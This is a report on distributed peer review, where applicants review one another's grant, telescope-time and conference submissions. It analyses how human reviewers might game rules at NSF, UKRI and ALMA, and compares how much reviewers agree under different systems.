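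Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, rechecked the study and found that its results held up when they treated extreme values differently and divided the rankings into quarters instead of thirds. The main doubt is how far the findings apply elsewhere. Neighbours who see one another's shops every day may know more than reviewers who read a proposal once, and they may have closer ties to protect.

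### Paying for honest reports

Hussam and colleagues also tried to restore honesty with payments. They used peer prediction, which compares people's reports with one another, because they would not know the true returns until much later and so couldn't pay for accuracy directly. Olckers and Walsh explain that each owner ranked the others and predicted what the others would report.

A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose each person says whether Ben is one of the best in the group and predicts how likely another member is to say yes. The organiser pays for a predicted probability p by the formula

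2p − p² if the answer turns out to be yes, and 1 − p² if it is no.

On average, this formula pays the most when p is what the person really believes. To reward Ana's opinion of Ben as well, the organiser takes Chloe's prediction, say 60 per cent, and raises it to 100 per cent if Ana says yes or lowers it by the same amount, to 20 per cent, if Ana says no. The organiser then pays Ana by the same formula, scoring the adjusted prediction against Dev's answer.

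If Ana thinks well of Ben, that is a sign that Dev does too, so she may put the chance that Dev will say yes at 70 per cent, higher than Chloe did. She then earns more on average by honestly saying yes (0.70) than by saying no (0.54). If she thinks poorly of Ben and puts the chance at 50 per cent, she earns more on average by honestly saying no (0.66) than by saying yes (0.50).

The payments work only if Ana expects the others to be honest and values the payment more than improving a friend's chance of a grant. In Amravati, Rigol and colleagues found that the payments fully corrected the distortion the grants had caused. Few people could work out the payment formula in their heads, so the payments may have helped partly by showing that accuracy mattered.

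Making people report in public also improved accuracy significantly. But when people review one another repeatedly, openness may also encourage them to return favours. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which members of six research laboratories solved problems and reviewed one another's solutions. In the open version, each solution that a player accepted raised the chance that others would accept her next one by 2 per cent, a small effect that was only just statistically significant. The closed version showed no such effect.

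### Students, conferences and grant rounds

Evidence from peer grading is mostly about how harshly and how accurately students grade. Olckers and Walsh cite an analysis by Piech and colleagues (2013) of 3,600 students, each of whom graded four others. Some consistently gave high or low marks, and some were much less reliable than others. But the analysis doesn't compare courses where students compete for marks with courses where they don't, so it can't show how much of this was strategic.

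Impartial rules give reviewers less reason to read carefully, and reviewers seem to put in less effort under them. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment on peer-assessed hiring by Kotturi and colleagues (2020) as evidence. Switching to an impartial rule may therefore lead to fewer dishonest reviews but more careless ones.

Reviewers who rank honestly but know little can also look as if they are manipulating the result. According to Olckers and Walsh, when researchers asked residents of Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, to rank their neighbours by wealth, many of the rankings contradicted one another, and they matched other measures of wealth only weakly. A rule that punished disagreement would have punished many honest residents.

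None of these studies measures how often people mark down rivals at large conferences or in grant rounds where applicants review one another. Rabinovitz and colleagues' 2026 work on collusion doesn't either, because it relied on simulated cheating. An organiser who knows who reviewed what could repeat the Threadless comparison, since many people review in some years without submitting anything. She would still need to allow for reviewers who are stricter in years when they have just written a paper.

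### Whom people help and whom they hurt

The strongest evidence is for people marking others down to improve their own chances. This motive depends on who is competing for the same prize rather than on lasting ties. At Threadless, the same two designers rated each other differently when they were competing than when they weren't, so old rivalries can't fully explain the low ratings.

The rules of a contest can create rivals. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment with groups of two men and two women. The two members whom the group judged to be the best performers earned more. When the organisers guaranteed one of the higher payments to a woman, women became more likely to under-report other women's work. The observation network also matters, because a reviewer can target her closest rival only if she knows whose work is about as good as her own.

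The Amravati study provides good evidence that people favour their friends and relatives. There is much less evidence about how they treat enemies. Bloch and colleagues assume in their model that people lie to hurt someone they dislike when they have nothing to gain, but none of these experiments tests that assumption. The experiments also don't test whether reviewers favour their co-authors, which is the main concern when an organiser uses the authorship graph to decide who may review whom.

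## What do funders, observatories and conferences do, and what does it guarantee?

Distributed peer review (DPR) is a procedure in which the applicants to a competition review one another's applications. It began as a cure for overwork. In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 applications for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory (ESO). At 20 minutes each, they would take a full working week on top of his teaching. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed sharing the work among the applicants:

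1. Each applicant receives a few applications from her own subfield and ranks them in the order she expects the community to choose.
2. The organiser combines the rankings by Borda scoring.
3. The organiser compares each applicant's ranking with the combined list. Applicants whose rankings match it well move a few places up the list, and those whose rankings match it badly move a few places down.
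4. An applicant who misses the reviewing deadline drops out of the competition.

Merrifield and Saari tested the idea on 100 simulated applications, assuming that reviewers could not tell apart applications within ten places of each other. When each reviewer ranked eight applications, the combined list was about as accurate as the reviewers themselves. When 5 per cent of reviewers reversed their rankings and 10 per cent ranked at random, the comparison in step 3 separated most of these reviewers from the honest ones.

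Observatories began with small trials. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that, in a 2014 trial with Canadian-led proposals, there was some correlation between the applicants' ranking and the usual committee's grades. The ranking and grades agreed fairly well on the weakest proposals, but the trial did not include the proposals that the committee liked best. ESO later ran a trial in which volunteers reviewed 172 proposals, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022).

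### A bonus for agreeing with the others

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) brought the idea to research grants with a pilot in 2013, and NSF credited the design to Merrifield and Saari. It divided proposals into groups of 25 to 40, and each applicant ranked seven others from her group. An applicant whose ranking matched the combined list could rise by up to two places. If D is the total number of places by which her ranking differs from the combined list, her bonus in places is about

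2 · (1 − D/24),

because D is 24 when she puts all seven in exactly the wrong order.

A reviewer loses much more of this bonus for a crude lie than for a careful one. Suppose Ana's closest rival wrote the best of the seven proposals she reviews, and she ranks it last but leaves the other six in order. His proposal is six places out and the others are one place out each, so D is 12 and Ana loses one place of her bonus. Her rival loses six of his 42 possible points. In a group of 25 with evenly spread scores, he drops three or four places. If he is the only person keeping Ana from a grant, the lie may help her more than the smaller bonus hurts her.

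Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated groups of 25 in which 15 per cent of proposals won funding. Without the bonus, the applicant with the fifth-best proposal could raise her chance by as much as 30 percentage points by reversing her ranking, but with the bonus, doing so lowered her chance by about eight points. They did not test subtler lies, and they acknowledge that some might still help an applicant.

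The bonus did not deter favours. In one simulation, the applicant with the eighth-best proposal reviewed a friend's, which was the sixth-best. She ranked it first and reversed the order of the rest. Her friend's chance of funding rose by nearly 30 percentage points, while her own fell by only 0.3. Such opportunities are common in small groups. When each of 25 people reviews seven others chosen at random, a typical applicant reviews two people who also review her.

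Merrifield and Saari suggested telling all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative work. Each reviewer would then expect the others to do so, and the reward for agreement would not discourage support for daring proposals. But Naghizadeh and Liu found that controversy distorts the results even when reviewers report honestly. In their simulation, about half of the reviewers overrated a controversial proposal and the rest underrated it. This hurt a proposal that deserved third place, because praise could hardly raise it while criticism pulled it down. A weaker proposal that would not normally win funding gained from the same disagreement.

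### How the UKRI rules work

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, plans to halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031. As part of that plan, it announced that from October 2026 it would use DPR more where it expects many applications. It described earlier trials by two of its research councils as promising, and it is working on DPR with funders in the United States, Germany and Canada.

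UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review*, its August 2026 rules for a funding round on sustainable AI technologies, describes a procedure much closer to the partition rules of the theory than NSF's was:

1. Each team of applicants names up to two of its members as reviewers and receives between six and ten applications to review.
2. UKRI divides the applications into two pools. Teams in pool A review only applications from pool B, and teams in pool B review only applications from pool A.
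3. Nobody reviews an application from her own institution, and no two reviewers review each other.
4. Reviewers have four weeks to score each application from 1 to 6 and justify the score in writing.
5. Independent moderators check the reviews and advise UKRI which ones to exclude.
6. UKRI ranks the applications within each pool by average score. It then puts them into three tiers: priority for funding, possible funding and no funding.
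7. UKRI may adjust the final selection to balance research fields, regions and organisations.

UKRI assigns reviewers by what it calls a ring allocation method, but doesn't give the details. A simple ring that prevents reciprocal reviews would place 100 applications in a circle, alternating between the pools, and have each team review the next eight applications from the other pool. Every application gets eight reviews, and no team reviews an application more than 15 places ahead. Two teams can't review each other, because the distances from one to the other and back add up to 100. Longer exchanges of favours are also difficult, because the shortest chain of reviews that returns to its starting point includes eight teams. An organiser who swaps reviewers to avoid conflicts of interest would need to check that the swaps haven't created a shorter chain.

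### Can a reviewer's scores affect her own result?

UKRI assures applicants that the scores they give cannot affect the score-based ranking of their own application. This is correct for the ranking within a pool. If Ana is in pool A, her position depends on the scores that pool B's reviewers give to pool A, which she cannot influence. Excluding unreliable reviews doesn't change this if the moderators judge each review by its text and by other reviews of the same application. Pool B's reviewers write all the reviews of Ana's application, so nothing she writes can make one of them look inconsistent with the others.

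However, a proposal's position in its pool may not decide whether it is funded, because UKRI does not explain how it shares the tiers or the money between the pools. If each pool gets a fixed number of places, Ana still can't affect her own result. But if UKRI merges the two lists by average score and funds the best ten, she can. Suppose Ben, in pool B, is tenth with an average of 4.625 from eight reviews, and Ana is eleventh with 4.5. If Ana gives Ben a 3 instead of the 5 he deserves, his average falls to 4.375 and she is funded instead of him.

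Fixing the number of places in each pool prevents this but, like any quota, can exclude strong applications. If each pool has 20 applications and five grants, about one of the ten best applications loses out on average, even if every score is accurate. Exact Dollar Partition, which sets each pool's share using points from reviewers in other pools, can help only if there are at least three pools. With two, each reviewer must give all her points to the other pool, so pools of equal size always get equal shares.

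Balancing the portfolio can also link the pools. Suppose Ana, in pool A, and Ben, in another pool, propose similar projects, and UKRI wants to fund only one of them. If Ben is in the top tier and Ana in the middle one, UKRI will probably choose Ben. Ana could improve her chance by scoring him low enough to move him down a tier. This wouldn't change her rank in pool A, so UKRI's assurance would still be literally true.

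All the applications in which a reviewer has an interest must also be in the same pool. If Ana leads an application in pool A and is a junior partner on another in pool B, her scores in pool B can help the second application. Gus, the author with papers on both sides of a conference, presents the same problem. UKRI does not explain how it would handle such a case.

The two pools don't stop reviewers from favouring friends or marking down rivals. Reviewers can see who the applicants are, because UKRI's online system cannot make applications anonymous. If Ana gives a friend's application in pool B a 6 instead of a 3, its average over eight reviews rises by 0.375. The ban on reciprocal reviews stops the friend from reviewing Ana's application in return, but Ana may want to help anyway. Excluding colleagues from the same institution prevents some reviews between friends, but not those between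 co-authors at different universities, and it does little about rivalries. UKRI avoids obvious conflicts of interest and otherwise relies on reviewers to declare their own.

The moderators may catch some biased scores. But the rules contain repeated warnings about unjustified low scores and no similar penalty for unjustified praise, so a reviewer seems to run less risk by helping a friend than by hurting an enemy.

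### Rejecting applicants who review badly

UKRI automatically rejects an application if its reviewers miss the deadline without a good excuse, and it may reject one whose reviewers do consistently poor work. This breaks impartiality on purpose, because what Ana sends in can now change her own chance. In a simple form, her chance is

p if her reviews are acceptable, and 0 if they are not,

where p does not depend on her scores. Under an ordinary impartial rule, she has no selfish reason to read the other applications at all. Here she has a reason to do acceptable work, but no reason to do better than that.

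If honest and careful reviews always pass, Ana still gains nothing by lying. But some honest reviewers may look dishonest. For example, a strict reviewer who happens to receive several weak applications may raise her scores to avoid suspicion.

The penalty could let Ana gain by lying about an applicant in the other pool. Suppose Ana and Chloe, who are both in pool A, review Dev's weak application in pool B. Chloe honestly gives it a 2, but Ana gives it a 6, which makes Chloe's score look more suspicious. If the moderators decide that Chloe is gaming the system and UKRI rejects her application, Ana moves up a place in pool A. This would probably be rare, since the moderators read the written reasons and look for consistently low scores. They could prevent it by deciding whether to reject a reviewer's application without looking at the scores her competitors gave.

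The threat does seem to make people meet deadlines. When the ALMA telescope in Chile first used DPR for most of its observing time in 2021, reviewers completed 1,492 of 1,497 sets of reviews on time. The observatory briefly extended the deadline for the other five and rejected only one proposal for missing reviews, Donovan Meyer and colleagues report.

Some British schemes use the penalty but do not describe any pools. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* covers applications for time on publicly funded AI computers. It asks each applicant to review up to five other applications. Applicants who review late or consistently give unsupported scores lose their own applications. The guidance does not prevent a reviewer from improving her own position by giving a low score that she can justify.

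### Ten proposals out of 1,600

ALMA, the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array, runs the largest distributed peer review (DPR) system in astronomy. In 2025, 1,106 people reviewed 1,595 proposals. Under the 2026 rules, set out in ALMA's *Overview of Distributed Peer Review*, each proposal team names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals from 1 (strongest) to 10 (weakest). One person may review on behalf of up to three proposals, ranking a separate set of ten for each. ALMA drops the worst rank each proposal receives, averages the other nine and adjusts the averages for the number of proposals in each scientific category.

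Carpenter, Corvillón and Shah (2024) explain in *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy* that ALMA assigns reviewers by expertise, after excluding known conflicts of interest. It identifies close collaborators from their past proposals, much like using an authorship graph. ALMA's published rules describe no partition, and Carpenter and colleagues call dishonest reviewing by competitors an open challenge.

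Ana can therefore affect her own position at ALMA only slightly. She can't change her own average, and the only proposals she can push below hers are the ones she reviews. With one set of ten, she can gain at most ten places out of about 1,600, and with three sets at most 30.

The adjustment for scientific category can make these places worth more. Suppose ALMA divides each proposal's position in its category by the size of the category, as it used to do with panels. In a category of 320 proposals, ten places are about 3 per cent of the list, or 50 places among all 1,600. Ana could gain that much only if all ten proposals she reviews were just ahead of her own and she pushed every one of them behind it. But she has to rank them, so moving one down moves others up.

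Ana can hurt a single rival much more than she can help herself. Suppose he deserves a 2 from her, and the worst of his other nine ranks is an 8. If she gives him a 10, ALMA drops the 10 instead of the 8, so the 8 now counts. His average rises by 6/9, or about 0.67. If he was just inside the best 15 per cent, he falls by roughly 200 places, judging by how widely ALMA's average ranks vary. Ana gains at most one place from his fall. So at ALMA, marking someone down makes far more sense as revenge than as self-promotion.

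ALMA hides the names of proposers and reviewers from each other, which offers some protection, though people in a small field may still guess whose proposal they are reading. A reviewer can also tell ALMA that a proposal conflicts with her own, and the observatory will replace it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This mostly keeps honest people from judging their direct competitors, because someone who wants to mark a rival down has no reason to report the conflict.

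ALMA's published rules also don't ban reciprocal reviews. If it assigned reviewers at random, about 50 pairs would judge each other's proposals. If each reviewer read only within one of five scientific categories, there would be about 50 pairs in each category, or 250 in total. A ban would probably reduce the assigned reviewers' expertise only slightly, as it did in tests on conference data.

When reviewers are matched closely to proposals by expertise, fewer of them compare proposals across topics. After ALMA adopted a new assignment method in 2023, reviewers called themselves experts on 65 per cent of their proposals, up from 45 per cent. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that random assignment would make the final ranking about 14 per cent less uncertain if all reviewers were equally expert. ALMA also limits how many proposals on some niche topics one person may review, so that the same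 small group does not keep judging the whole topic.

| | NSF pilot, 2013 | ALMA, 2026 | UKRI round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals each reviewer reads | 7 of 25 to 40 | 10 of about 1,600, for each set | 6 to 10 per team |
| What reviewers submit | ranking | ranking | scores |
| Most places a reviewer can gain by marking others down | 7 | 10 for each set, before the category adjustment | 0 within her pool |
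| Reward or penalty for reviewing | bonus of up to two places, removal for missing reviews | disqualification for missing or bad-faith reviews | rejection for late or consistently poor reviews |
| Ban on reciprocal reviews | none described | none described | yes |

### Conferences that require authors to review

Large machine-learning conferences also make authors review, but they tie each paper less closely to its reviewer. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, ICLR, NeurIPS and the ACL conferences on language processing ask one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer. ICLR and ACL accept only people with a sufficient record, and one person can fill this role for several submissions. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions came without such a reviewer, and conferences recruit other reviewers to fill the gap.

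A conference reviewer has little to gain for her own paper by marking down others. Even if she could get six competing papers rejected, hers would move up at most six places among the 30,709 submissions NeurIPS received in 2026, and the conference doesn't have to accept a fixed number of papers.

Favours and grudges matter more at conferences, because a paper usually gets only three reviews. Carpenter and colleagues describe a process in which authors can answer their reviewers, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. This gives people a chance to spot an unfair review, but it also makes impartiality impossible to prove, because no fixed formula turns the reviews into a result.

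### Would other reviewers choose the same winners?

An impartial procedure can still choose almost at random if reviewers disagree enough. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared eight rounds of traditional panels with five rounds of distributed peer review (DPR), covering more than 20,000 proposals. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ranks each proposal received. Panel members gave scores instead of ranks, so Carpenter and Corvillón used the scores to simulate how those members would have ranked sets of ten proposals.

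| | Typical dispersion | Proposals with both a best and a worst rank | How often two reviewers order a pair of proposals the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 2.63 | 26% | 56–57% |
| Panels before discussion | 2.59 | similar to DPR | 56–57% |
| Panels after discussion | 2.40 | 17% | 63–71% |

If reviewers ranked proposals at random, the dispersion would be about 2.9, and two reviewers would order a pair the same way half the time. Donovan Meyer and colleagues calculated that even if all reviewers agreed perfectly, the dispersion would be about 1.1, because each proposal's rank depends on which others are in the set. Both systems are therefore much closer to random ranking than to perfect agreement.

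Applicants who review one another seem to agree about as much as panel members who have not yet talked. Panel members agree somewhat more after discussion, but this doesn't prove that their choices are better, because they may persuade one another of something that another panel would reject. The comparison is also not an experiment, because ALMA began hiding applicants' names at about the same time.

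Carpenter and Corvillón found no sign that DPR narrowed the range of topics. The best 15 per cent of proposals covered 79 per cent of topics under DPR and 75 per cent under panels. This is only weak evidence against Merrifield and Saari's worry about cautious choices, because a cautious proposal and a daring one can be on the same topic.

ALMA also surveyed reviewers about the quality of comments that others had written. They rated 54 per cent as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as low quality, and they rated students' reviews about as highly as those of senior researchers. Only 21 per cent of reviewers answered, and they were more engaged than the rest. If 10 per cent of reviews are low quality, about 65 per cent of applicants get at least one low-quality review among their ten.

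The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tested DPR by judging the same 140 proposals in two ways. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that 323 applicants reviewed four or five proposals each and recommended ten for funding. The foundation's staff drew up a separate shortlist, from which a panel of eight experts recommended eleven. Only three proposals received both recommendations. Random selections of ten and eleven would share fewer than one on average, so the two methods favoured some of the same qualities but mostly chose different proposals.

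Part of the difference was due to chance. When the evaluators repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only 5.49 of the ten proposals that DPR had recommended kept their places, so a perfect match with the panel was unlikely. The panel is also not a reliable standard of merit, since a different eight experts might have chosen differently, and the staff may have removed some of the applicants' favourites before the panel saw them.

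The most direct test of how much chance affects selection is the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, which the conference first ran in 2014 and repeated in 2021. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports that the second committee again rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on about a quarter. The two real committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, each picked between 25 and 29 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists.

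More reviews help, and DPR makes them easier to get because every application brings its own reviewer. Suppose v is the share of the variation in single reviews that comes from real differences between the proposals. If the rest is independent noise, the average scores from two separate sets of n reviewers have a correlation of

n · v / (1 + (n − 1) · v),

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The published figures imply the following values.

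| | v | Correlation with three reviews | Correlation with ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Foundation | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| ALMA | about 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | about 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The NeurIPS figure for three reviews is the correlation the conference measured, and the other NeurIPS figures are estimates. The low values for the Volkswagen Foundation may reflect its interdisciplinary call, which asked people to compare very different projects. All these figures describe how far reviewers agree, not how often they are right. If reviewers share a prejudice against unusual work, adding more reviews will make the result more predictable without correcting the prejudice.

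DPR spreads the work over many more people, but it does not reduce the total. ALMA's last full round of panels needed about 10,700 reviews, compared with nearly 16,000 under DPR in 2025. ALMA expects a set of ten proposals to take two to three days to review, so 1,595 sets take between 3,200 and 4,800 working days.

### Luck compared with strategy

The same figures can be used to compare the effect of a strategic review with that of chance. At ALMA, the average of ten ranks has a typical error of 2.63/√10, or about 0.83. The table shows how this affects a proposal at the edge of the best 15 per cent, and gives the same estimate for a group of 25 with seven reviews each and a similar level of disagreement.

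| | ALMA, 1,600 proposals | Group of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical loss from unlucky reviewers | 280 places | 5 places |
| Typical gain from lucky reviewers | 160 places | 3 places |
| Most a reviewer can gain by marking others down | 10 places, or about 50 after the category adjustment | 7 places |

Luck could therefore improve an ALMA applicant's result much more than lying could. The observatory would probably improve its choices more by getting better reviews than by dividing its applicants into pools. In a group of 25, a lie could matter as much as luck, so pools are worth some loss of accuracy. Most grant rounds fall between these cases. An applicant who reviews eight of 100 applications could gain up to eight places by lying, which is too many to ignore when only 10 or 15 can win.

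Pools don't protect an applicant from a reviewer with a grudge, whatever the size of the round. The hostile rank in the ALMA example pushed a rival down about 200 places, nearly as much as a typical run of bad luck would. Averaging many reviews limits the damage, and so does dropping the worst one, though only partly. Hiding applicants' names makes it harder for reviewers to target someone, but UKRI can't hide them until it changes its online system.
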